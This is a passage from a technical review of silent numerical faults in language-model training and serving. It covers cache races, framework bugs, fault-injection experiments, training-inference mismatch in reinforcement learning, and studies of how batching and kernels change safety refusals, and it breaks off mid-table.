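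A second race occurred in a server component called HiCache, which keeps some cached data outside GPU memory and loads it when a request needs it. One stream loaded the data while another ran the model, and nothing ensured that the load finished before the model read the data. The engineers added a wait between the two streams, as DeepSpeed's developers did for the training races described earlier.

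According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, the first fix reduced the rate of anomalies from more than 0.001% to less than 0.0003%. The company handles hundreds of millions of agent calls a day. For every hundred million calls, these rates correspond to more than 1,000 anomalies before the fix and fewer than 300 after it.

Zhipu also found a way to detect affected answers with little extra computation. Its servers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. When the cache held the wrong data, the main model rejected almost all the drafts. When the model repeated itself, it accepted nearly all of them because the text was easy to predict. The servers now stop an answer if the average accepted length is below 1.4 tokens after the first 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate is above 96%. These checks can catch gibberish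 and loops, but probably not a fluent wrong answer like the one GRIEF's developers provoked by corrupting a cache.

### Text from other customers' requests

A related fault at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, exposed customers' data. In October, Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributed the fault to a mismatch in the company's settings that triggered a bug in SGLang. Between August 27 and September 9, 155 answers contained text from other customers' requests, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), a German news report.

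Cloudflare had set the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but its prefill servers had cache space for only 681,280. The company knew about the gap and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang rejected them internally by replacing each with a one-token placeholder, but the placeholder continued through the system like a normal request. The prefill server wrote one page of cache, but the decode server read all the pages reserved for the original prompt. The remaining pages still held data from earlier requests, because inference programs save time by not clearing memory between users.

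Customers received fluent answers with no error message. Cloudflare's tests had checked only status codes and speed. Another SGLang user had reported the bug in July, but described it as garbling output rather than leaking data.

This was a logic error combined with a wrong setting, since it occurred regardless of the order of operations. But while investigating it, SGLang's developers described a wider class of faults in which, as in Zhipu's first race, a request is cancelled during a transfer and the late writes land in another request's cache. KIberblick reports that it affected default configurations from early 2025 onward. SGLang now offers a checksum so the decode server can verify the cache it receives, but it is off by default because it takes extra time.

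### Synchronisation errors and safety in these incidents

Only the two GLM-5 faults were clearly synchronisation errors:

| Incident | Fault | Synchronisation error? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | Wrong results from inference kernels | Unknown |
| Claude, 2025 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | No |
| Claude, 2025 | Misconfigured TPU optimisation | Unknown |
| Claude, 2025 | Compiler error in approximate top-k | No |
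| Claude Code, 2026 | Changes to settings, stored reasoning and instructions | No |
| GLM-5, 2026 | Late writes to reused cache memory | Yes |
| GLM-5, 2026 | Model reads the cache before it has loaded | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare, 2026 | Wrong cache setting and a logic error in SGLang | No |

Companies choose which incidents to publish, so the table says little about how common each type is.

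None of these accounts covers how a fault affected refusals or other safety behaviour. Anthropic lists safety evaluations among its usual checks but gives no results for the models while the bugs were active. In principle, its compiler error could have changed a refusal into a different reply by dropping the most probable first token when that token began the refusal. The Cloudflare incident was a security failure that affected whose data an answer contained, not which requests the model would carry out.

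### The Gemma 3 error and how Ekka finds such faults

Outsiders can fully examine errors in open-source frameworks. For example, when developers ran Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 in vLLM, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, was nearly 30% lower than in Hugging Face's Transformers library, with no warning or error message.

Gu and colleagues show how the fault affected a simple problem. A customer orders two sandwiches at $7.50, two bags of chips at $1.50 and two cookies at $1.00, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. In Transformers, the model correctly added $15, $3 and $2 to get $20, then added the fee and tip to get $29. In vLLM, it worked out the same three amounts but added 15 + 15 + 15 to get 45, and gave a total of $100, although a subtotal of $45 would have led to $59.

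The cause was a wrong setting for sliding-window attention, which lets each token use information only from a limited number of recent tokens. Gemma 3 uses sliding-window attention in five of every six layers, while the sixth can use the whole text. vLLM applied the window to every layer, so no layer could directly use tokens from before the window. Developers took three months to find the fault, although it was deterministic and involved no synchronisation.

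Gu and colleagues built Ekka to shorten such searches. It runs the same model and prompt in the suspect framework and in a trusted one, then looks for the first component whose output is wrong. It works in three steps, and a language model carries out much of the first two.

The first step, component mapping, matches the parts of the two programs that do the same job. Components with the same name can do different jobs. For example, both frameworks have a component called `RotaryEmbedding`, which deals with word order, but the Transformers version calculates a set of rotations and the vLLM version applies them. The language model reads the code when a name is ambiguous, and a separate program checks that the model has matched every component or explained why there is no match.

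The second step, activation alignment, makes the outputs comparable. In one example, Transformers computes three attention arrays, with 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers per token, while vLLM produces a single array with 2,048. Ekka's language model writes a short Python program that joins the three arrays in the right order. It can use examples from models known to work, and another check rejects code whose output has the wrong shape.

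In the third step, Ekka separates errors from rounding. It runs the trusted framework in both low and full precision and calculates, for each component:

error ratio = (distance of the suspect output from the full-precision output) / (distance of the trusted low-precision output from the full-precision output)

A very small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose rounding alone puts the trusted output at a distance of 2 from the full-precision result. If the suspect output is 2.2 away, the ratio is 1.1, which is normal. If it is 14 away, the ratio is 7, and rounding is an unlikely explanation. TTrace similarly measures rounding before setting a tolerance.

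Ekka uses a threshold of 1.5 for the ratio. In tests by Gu and colleagues, at least 99% of correct components had ratios below 1.41, while faulty ones had ratios from 3.13 to 1,093.75. Errors spread to later components, so the tool looks for the earliest point after which the ratio stays high. A spike that disappears at once more likely comes from a mistake in the alignment.

The researchers tested Ekka on 17 real bugs in vLLM and SGLang. In each attempt, Ekka listed three components, and the attempt counted as correct if the faulty one was among them. Ekka was correct on the first attempt in 80% of cases and within five attempts in 88%. Its first-attempt accuracy was 28 and 34 percentage points higher than that of two general-purpose coding agents using the same language model. A diagnosis cost about $30.

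Ekka also diagnosed four open bugs, and developers confirmed all four. The bugs included a missing start-of-text token that lowered Gemma 3's mathematics score and an error in recording GPU operations for a speech-recognition model. One of the four is also among the benchmark's 17 test cases.

These results do not extend to race conditions. Gu and colleagues chose bugs they could reproduce, and left out some that needed newer GPUs, larger machines or very specific timing. They say Ekka is less suitable for concurrency bugs because it needs a difference that appears every time. Ekka might also have missed Anthropic's top-k error, since recording the outputs of neighbouring operations could have changed the result. Gu and colleagues measured where the faults were and how they affected accuracy, but did not test refusals.

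### Testing an endpoint from outside

Most customers of a commercial service cannot inspect its kernels or intermediate results. They can only send requests and examine the replies. Because models choose tokens at random, a single odd reply is weak evidence of a bug, so outsiders have to compare many replies statistically.

Model equality testing compares the distribution of an endpoint's outputs with that of a reference model. Suppose a trusted copy answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time. A tester asks the endpoint the same question 100 times and gets 55 yeses. Random variation would typically move the count by about 4.6, so a shortfall of 15 or more would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. The tester therefore has good evidence that the endpoint is not running the same model in the same way. In practice, a tester would use many prompts and compare whole replies.

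This requires a reference copy, which is usually available only for open-weight models. Small changes are also hard to detect. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study in which output-based checks were unreliable when a provider had quantised a model (stored its weights with fewer bits to save memory) or replaced it for only some requests. It also mentions the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks how other companies serve one family of models.

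A more sensitive test uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. These can reveal changes too small to alter the text of a reply. If a token's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.49, for example, its log probability falls from −0.693 to −0.713, but the model will usually pick the same token as before.

Log probabilities vary between identical requests, partly because many kernels lack batch invariance. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, account for this variation by comparing averages. If the values typically vary by 0.02, a shift of 0.005 can't be detected from a single request. With 400 requests before the shift and 400 after it, the difference between the two averages would typically vary by only 0.0014 by chance, so the shift is clear.

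The test uses only one token of output per request. Chauvin and colleagues found that it could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and cost a thousandth as much as earlier methods, which makes regular monitoring affordable. However, it works only if the provider discloses log probabilities. It also compares an endpoint with its own earlier results, so it would miss a fault present from the first measurement, as the Gemma 3 error could have been.

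An average can also hide rare but severe errors. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) therefore measures both how far an endpoint's outputs typically differ from the expected distribution and how large the most extreme deviations are. The same services sometimes ranked differently on the two measures. The results suggest that extreme deviations may matter more in long tasks, where one bad step can spoil everything that follows.

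Even a sensitive test may never encounter a rare fault. Zhipu gave a lower bound of 0.001% for the rate of its anomalies, and at that rate a tester would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Short test prompts would never have triggered the Cloudflare leak, which required more than 681,280 tokens. A tester whose requests kept going to a correctly configured server could have missed Anthropic's routing error, even in the hour when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

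A test that detects a change does not show its cause. The provider may have released a new version, quantised the model to save money, changed a hidden instruction or introduced a kernel bug. An outsider can report when the change began and which prompts reveal it, but finding the faulty operation usually requires access to the provider's software.

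## Experiments that disturb the arithmetic on purpose

In fault injection, researchers add errors of a chosen size, place and frequency to a correct program, so they can compare its behaviour with a fault-free run. Most case reports lack this comparison. Most fault-injection studies of language models imitate silent data corruption in hardware, while other experiments change only how numbers are rounded.

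### Flipped bits in training

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) corrupted matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Their tool flipped one bit in an input to a multiply instruction and restored it immediately afterwards, so the error affected only that calculation. Without injected errors, runs with the same random seed were exactly repeatable, so any difference in the weights came from the injected errors.

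The models used bfloat16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits (the digits of the number). Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2, 4, 16, 256 or more, depending on the bit, and the opposite change divides it by the same factor. In the first experiment, errors struck one training step in ten on average:

| Bits flipped | Change to the number | Effect on the smallest model after 1,000 steps |
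|---|---|---|
| Sign | Positive becomes negative, or the reverse | None measurable |
| Mantissa | At most 50% | None measurable |
| Lowest three exponent bits | A factor of 2, 4 or 16 | None measurable |
| Next two exponent bits | A factor of 256 or 65,536 | Higher loss |
| Top three exponent bits | A factor of at least 4 billion | Invalid numbers (NaN) |

Errors in the forward pass rarely changed the final loss, although some caused brief spikes. Errors in the backward pass did more harm because they corrupted the gradients directly. The gradient norm was normally about 2, but some of these errors raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Every corrupted kernel changed the final weights, even when the loss matched that of the clean run.

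Gradient clipping prevented much of the damage, but it failed when the gradient norm became infinite. The scaling factor is the limit divided by the norm, so it became zero and erased every gradient for that step. In a run on many GPUs, one faulty GPU could therefore waste a step for all of them, though Altenbernd and colleagues tested only one GPU.

An error's frequency mattered as much as its size. The clean model's loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30. With a severe error in one backward kernel, the loss was 7.38 when the error occurred at every step, 4.77 at one step in ten, 4.33 at one in a hundred, and 4.30 at one in a thousand.

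In longer runs of 10,000 steps, severe errors occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. The largest model's loss rose from 3.26 to 3.34 and the smallest model's from 3.50 to 3.61. Clean runs had reached those losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each error set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The researchers chose two of the most vulnerable kernels and an error rate well above that of real hardware, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to normal operation.

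### Spikes that fade and damage that lasts

The errors that cause the largest spikes in the loss do not necessarily cause the most lasting damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared errors in different parts of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its attention layers compare a query from each token with keys from the tokens before it to determine how much of each earlier token's value to add to the output.

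In one experiment, researchers trained two models with about 130 million weights each. In 1% of training steps, they corrupted 100,000 numbers in the output of one component by flipping four random bits in each number. They recorded the largest rise in loss and the rise that remained at the end of training, and compared these with the differences among runs without corruption.

Errors in the values and in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, caused large spikes in the loss that mostly faded. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest increase by the end. Softmax probably explains this, because it turns attention scores into weights between 0 and 1. A huge error in a score therefore can't make the output huge, but it can make a token draw on the wrong part of the text. The model then learns from an output that is wrong but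 normal in size.

In the backward pass, the size of the gradients mattered more than the component. Very small numbers have more zeros in their exponent bits, so a random bit flip is more likely to enlarge them.

Xia and colleagues then trained two larger models from random weights, injecting errors 813 times during a stretch of 814 steps. When each injection corrupted ten numbers, the Llama model's final loss rose by 0.017, which would be hard to see on a loss curve. But its most likely next token differed from the clean model's at 5.8% of positions, compared with 0.9% when the researchers' protection method was on. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per injection, training failed completely.

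### Training on faulty machines

Simulated bit flips may not resemble the errors of real defective chips. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore used 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both. All the healthy machines gave identical results, so the researchers could attribute every difference within a pair to the failed machine's hardware.

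On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the numbers in the attention outputs were wrong, while other machines had errors in fewer than one number in a billion, or none at all, during that test. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the gradient error at any single step was at most 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss curves on faulty machines were nearly identical to those on healthy machines, but the weights slowly drifted apart. They drifted at similar speeds on most of the faulty machines, even though the machines' error rates differed enormously. The researchers concluded that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that training itself then widens the gap. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of how serious a fault was.

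They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on question-answering tasks. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the model trained on the healthy machine scored 90.8%, and nearly all of those trained on faulty machines scored between 89.8% and 90.8%. Their answers differed from the first model's on at most about 6% of questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers, so the errors usually had no more effect than a change in data order.

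In one severe exception, the loss on one machine spiked near the end of training, and the finished model scored 0%. The same machine produced normal models on other tasks. A spike that late leaves too few steps to recover, so a fault that would be harmless earlier in training can ruin the model.

### Why races may behave differently

These experiments are only a rough guide to software faults, partly because race conditions usually cause smaller errors. A race typically replaces a number with an old value, a zero or a neighbouring number, and rarely multiplies it by 65,536. The Berlin results suggest that a single error of this kind usually has no measurable effect on the loss. Races that expose uninitialised memory can cause larger errors, because that memory can contain any value.

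However, a race condition can repeat the same error, as ByteDance's embedding race may have done with certain rare patterns of tokens. If 10,000 errors of equal size have random signs, they typically add up to √10,000 = 100 times one error, but they add up to 10,000 times one error if they all have the same sign. The injection studies chose the affected steps at random, not according to the tokens in the batch, so they could underestimate this kind of damage.

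Software faults can also affect more machines than hardware faults. In a run on 1,000 GPUs, a slightly wrong gradient from one defective chip is averaged with 999 correct ones, but a faulty kernel may be running on every GPU.

Some repairs for hardware faults won't work on software bugs. Altenbernd and colleagues watched for sudden jumps in the size of weight updates and recomputed any suspicious step. This brought the loss back to normal and added about 1% to the running time, but they had switched off the injected errors during the recomputation. A logic error would give the same wrong answer again, and a race condition might recur because the recomputed step uses the same tokens. A fault present from the first step might not cause a sudden jump for this method to detect.

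Measurement can hide the errors of real defective chips, just as it can hide races. In the study by Ma and colleagues, one machine made errors at every step in one experiment, but very few when the researchers stopped to compare results after each part of a layer. They think the extra synchronisation reduced the load on the chip.

*LLM-PRISM*, a 2026 study of permanent GPU faults, models a recurring bug more closely. A direct test would train otherwise matching models using a real kernel with and without one of its synchronization barriers, but none of these experiments did this.

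### Why a busy server rounds differently

Rounding experiments show how much a model can change when no number is seriously wrong. According to Thinking Machines, calculations for the same prompt can round differently during text generation mainly because the number of other requests on the server varies, rather than because of thread timing, which many people believe is the cause.

A server combines waiting requests into a batch. With a large batch, a kernel can give each row of numbers to one processor, which adds them from start to finish. With a small batch, many processors would have nothing to do, so a fast kernel splits each row among several processors and then combines their partial sums. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4:

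| Method | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 100 + 0.4 → 100, then + 0.4 → 100, then + 0.4 → 100 | 100 |
| Two processors | 100 + 0.4 → 100 and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, then 100 + 0.8 → 101 | 101 |

Each method gives the same result every time, but the kernel's choice of method depends on the server's load, which users can't see. This also happens on CPUs and TPUs.

A batch-invariant kernel has to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. In attention, for example, a kernel may divide 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250 to keep the processors busy, and use a different number of pieces under another load. Thinking Machines fixed the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Batch-invariant kernels ran more slowly in a test with 1,000 requests, where vLLM took 26 seconds with its normal kernels and 42 seconds with the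 improved batch-invariant ones.

### How one token redirects an answer

Thinking Machines prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

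Once the answers diverged, the model was continuing different texts, so even perfect arithmetic from then on would not make the answers match again. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that rounding caused the divergence.

Such splits occur where two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model chose "know", with a probability of 49.75%, over "have", at 43.91%. On a different set-up, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

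They ran four models on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely token, so accuracy should have been the same on every set-up. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12, in percentage points:

| Model | Test | bfloat16 | float16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
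| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, so near-ties have more chances to occur. Their answers to the same AIME problem typically varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. The 9.15 figure corresponds to fewer than three problems, because AIME 2024 is a mathematics contest with only 30. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by about one point. These figures show that scores are unstable, but they don't show that rounding makes models worse on average.

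Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to thread scheduling. But their experiment varied the hardware, the number of GPUs and the batch size, each of which can change the order even if timing doesn't vary. Their results therefore fit Thinking Machines' explanation just as well.

Using a KV cache can also change the rounding, because a program that reuses stored results adds numbers in a different order from one that recomputes the whole text. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared the two methods in float16 and found different outputs in all 31,500 pairs of runs. Rounding alone probably doesn't explain this, because most pairs differed from the first token, the two sets of probabilities were extremely far apart, and the models solved only 1% to 7% of the problems. The researchers attribute the low scores partly to a limit of 128 tokens, but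 a mistake in the set-up is also possible.

A shorter test in the same paper is more convincing, but it supports the narrower claim that caching occasionally changes a token. Over 32 tokens, caching changed about 1% of the token choices in float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic.

The effect of a larger error depends on where and when it occurs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) flipped one bit per answer in three models on 13 tests. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points. On multiple-choice questions, errors did the most harm while the model was producing its first token, which contained the answer, and almost none afterwards. Errors in the last three or four layers did more damage than errors in earlier layers because fewer layers remained to dampen them.

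In longer answers, errors at a few tokens mattered far more than errors at the rest. Huang and colleagues injected 100 errors at every fourth token of the solution to one school mathematics problem. The final answer was nearly always correct, but at two positions the errors reduced accuracy by up to 10%. They suggest that such tokens may be numbers used in the calculation, and that an error at a word like "the" changes little.

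### When generation and training use different kernels

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers. It writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of good answers more likely. To save time, developers usually generate the answers with a serving framework such as vLLM and compute the gradients with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The ratio between these is

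k = p / q

where p is the token's probability in the training software and q is its probability in the serving framework that generated it.

The training formula assumes that the model chose its tokens with probability p, but it actually used q. Suppose two words would lead to equally good answers, each with a score of 1. The training software gives each word 50%, but the serving framework picks the first one 51% of the time. In the simplest form of the update, choosing the first word raises its internal score by 0.5 units and choosing the second lowers it by 0.5. On average the first word gains

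0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01

although it is no better than the second. With matching probabilities the average change would be zero. If the serving framework keeps favouring the first word, the next update pushes in the same direction, so a tiny error can accumulate like a race that always corrupts the same row.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests this with VeXact, a serving program whose probabilities match the training software's exactly. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems. With vLLM, the model's average reward reached 0.574 around step 280 and then fell to 0.255, while its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training stayed stable, and the model reached an average reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

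They also trained a smaller model with GRPO, a method that uses each batch of answers for several updates. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its old one, which can come from either program:

| Source of the old probability | What happened to the reward |
|---|---|
| Training software recomputes it | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665 |
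| vLLM supplies it | Fell to about 0.4 |
| VeXact, where both values are the same | Stayed around 0.93 |

The average mismatch in these runs was small, but for a few tokens the two probabilities differed by a factor of almost 2.7. The usual warning signal, which measures how much the model has changed since it generated the answers, stayed near normal during the first decline in the recomputed run. In a separate test, the first ten updates moved 17.3% of token probabilities in the wrong direction with vLLM and none with VeXact.

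Thinking Machines saw a similar collapse with another model, whose reward crashed around step 318 without any correction. Training ran smoothly when the two programs matched exactly. But in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three mixture-of-experts models without a correction, and all three still improved slightly on average.

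### Repairing the mismatch

Importance correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by k, which is p/q. If p is 0.20 and q is 0.25, the token appears in 25% of samples, and a weight of 0.8 restores the intended share, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Exact correction is right on average but very noisy, because k can become very large when the serving framework samples a token to which it gave a low probability. If q is 0.001 and p is 0.1, that token's contribution is multiplied by 100.

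The ratio for a whole answer is even noisier because it is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each token's ratio is off by about 1% in a random direction, the product over 10,000 tokens is typically off by a factor of about 2.7.

Most methods therefore limit the ratio. Truncation caps it at a fixed value such as 2, and masking ignores tokens whose ratio lies outside a fixed range. Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed limit treats tokens unfairly, because

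k = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

where ε measures the disagreement between the programs as a difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). With the same disagreement of ε = 1, k is 1.02 for a token with p = 0.99 but 2.55 for one with p = 0.1. A fixed cap of 2 would cut only the second. Their own method, CIS, sets a cap of roughly 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), which is 3.07 for the uncertain token and 1.02 for the confident one.

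They compared the repairs on five mathematics tests, with three training runs for each. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Truncation at a fixed cap | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
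| Masking (IcePop) | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| float16 throughout | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

CIS performed best on every model, but its inventors ran the comparison, and some of its leads are no larger than the variation between runs. A badly chosen correction can be worse than none. Lowering the fixed cap to 1.13 reduced the first model's accuracy to 8.88%, far below its level before training.

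*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that two corrections, truncation and masking, sometimes only delayed a collapse in training, and proposes adjusting the learning rate instead. In the VeXact experiments, capping token ratios while also rejecting answers with a large total mismatch gave results close to those of the exact match, though rejecting answers can waste useful training data.

Higher precision reduces the rounding differences that cause the mismatch. As *FP8-RL* (2026) explains, Qi and colleagues proposed float16 for both programs because it rounds more finely than bfloat16. In the comparison above, float16 added at most 0.3 percentage points. All three models were mixtures of experts, in which a tiny difference can still send a token to a different expert. Another fix records which experts the serving framework chose and reuses those choices in training.

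Bitwise-identical kernels remove the mismatch completely, but they are slower and require developers to keep two large programs in exact agreement. According to *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 have built faster batch-invariant kernels.

If both programs use the same faulty kernel, their probabilities agree and k is always 1, so an exact match does not prove that the numbers are right. A fault in only one program should produce unusual values of k, so developers can use the ratio to look for bugs. But if the fault is in the final choice of a token, as in Anthropic's top-k error, the recorded q may be wrong, and the correction would then use the wrong ratio.

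## Evidence on refusals and other safety behaviour

The experiments described so far mostly measured loss, accuracy or reward rather than refusals. A fault in a kernel or framework could affect safety behaviour by four routes:

| Route | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A borderline refusal flips | A small error changes the first words of an answer, and the model goes on to help | Tested with rounding differences, not with a known bug |
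| Training loses some of its effect | Wrong updates weaken the habit of refusing | Only argued for kernel faults |
| Evaluation and deployment use different kernels | A model passes its safety tests on one system and behaves differently on another | Tested on 55 selected cases, otherwise argued |
| A safety classifier computes a wrong score | A separate model that screens requests lets a harmful one through | Tested on other kinds of classifier |

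Rounding can turn a refusal into a helpful answer when the first tokens of each are almost equally probable. If the first token of the refusal has a probability of 99%, rounding will not change the choice, but a bug like Anthropic's top-k error still could.

The argument about training is that companies usually teach a model to refuse near the end of training, on a small share of the data, so few later steps remain to repair damage from a bug at that stage.

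Many services also run a classifier that blocks a text when its score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.500, a rounding difference that moves a score from 0.499 to 0.501 causes the text to be blocked. Rounding can change the result only for scores this close to the threshold, while a kernel bug could shift any score.

### Refusals at different batch sizes

The most direct test of flipped refusals is *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026). Kadadekar, an independent researcher, gave models the same prompts in batches of different sizes and counted how often the label on the answer changed. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the changes. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and questions that test for social bias. Control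 prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, to show how often labels change on prompts unrelated to safety.

The first of four studies used three small models, with 1 to 3 billion weights, and 31,410 scored cases. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. In a repeat with 7,257 cases, using prompts chosen to show more changes, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%. Refusals therefore appeared about four times as likely to change as ordinary answers.

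Most of the apparent changes were scoring errors, because the automatic scorer could mistake a reworded refusal for a different decision. Kadadekar read 63 candidate cases and judged only 17 (27%) to be real changes in behaviour, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%.

This correction also weakens the comparison with capability labels, for which Kadadekar gives no corrected rate. Rewording causes fewer scoring errors when the right answer is one letter in a multiple-choice test, so these errors probably inflated the safety figure more than the capability figure. If the 0.16% describes safety labels, it is almost the same as the uncorrected 0.14% for capability labels, and scoring errors may explain much of the original gap.

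The second study extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the gap disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The rate of safety changes varied widely between models, from zero to 2.39%. The type of safety training did not explain the differences, although 15 models in four groups are too few to rule out a modest effect.

How often a model's text changed at all with batch size was a better predictor of the rate of safety changes, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a safety label can change only if the text does. An operator can still use the result by comparing texts automatically and then judging refusals, which is harder, only for the models whose text is unstable.

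The third study kept the batch size at eight and varied which other requests shared the batch. Kadadekar found no overall effect on safety across 14,250 records. But the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate from the first study, so it rules out a large effect but not a small one. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch. Keeping the batch size fixed also largely removes the main cause of rounding differences.

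The few changes in that study did lean in one direction:

| Study | Changes towards the unsafe answer | Changes towards the safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three models | 26 | 18 |
| 15 models | 81 | 159 |
| Different requests in the batch | 28 | 3 |

A split at least as uneven as 26 to 18 would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. A split of 28 to 3 would almost never occur by chance if the 31 changes were independent, but they come from three conditions, and one sensitive prompt may have changed in several of them. The paper also describes this study's scoring in two ways, as done by a language model in one place and by matching text patterns in another. In the 15-model study, which has the most data, two thirds of the changes went from compliance to refusal. Together, the counts do not show that batching makes models less safe.

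### The test with batch-invariant kernels

In the fourth study, Kadadekar took 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first study and ran them again on an H100 GPU, once with vLLM's standard kernels and once with its batch-invariant ones:

| Kernels | Cases | Labels changed | Texts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 22 | 25 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

All 22 changes concerned safety prompts. Batch-invariant kernels should produce zero changes if they work, but the test still shows that the 22 changes came from the kernels and not from another part of the server, such as its handling of prompts.

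Kadadekar's result also gives limited support to the argument about evaluation and deployment, because in the 55 cases tested, a safety test on one set of kernels would not always have predicted the model's answer on the other. But Kadadekar selected these cases because their answers had already changed once, so the 22 that changed again cannot be used to estimate how often the answer to an ordinary prompt would change. Only 15 of the 22 changed in the same direction as before, and the paper does not report how many would remain after a manual review like the one that removed 73% of the earlier candidates.

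All four studies test rounding-order variation. Kadadekar did not compare refusals with and without a deliberately introduced bug, such as a race condition or a miscompilation. Swapping the kernels would also remove the effect of a bug in the standard kernels that appears only at certain batch sizes, but the paper contains no evidence of one.

The studies therefore measure how many refusals are close enough to a tie for rounding errors to change them. A bug that causes larger errors could also change other refusals, and the studies do not estimate how many. Batch-invariant kernels would not protect against such a bug, since they can produce the same wrong result at every batch size.

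The evidence is also thin because Kadadekar alone designed the studies, judged the 63 cases and wrote the paper, and no second reviewer checked the judgements. The corrected rate depends on 17 cases. The models were small, ran at temperature zero and mostly used one serving program. Kadadekar acknowledges these limits and recommends that developers test refusals with the batch settings and kernels that will serve users, and run capability prompts alongside as a control. Kadadekar ranks batching as a lower risk than quantisation and advises checking quantised models first.

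### Ordinary sampling changes more refusals

Most chatbots run at temperatures above zero, so they choose tokens partly at random, and this alone changes many refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

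| What varied | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size at temperature 0 (Kadadekar) | Safety labels changed, automatic scoring | 0.51% |
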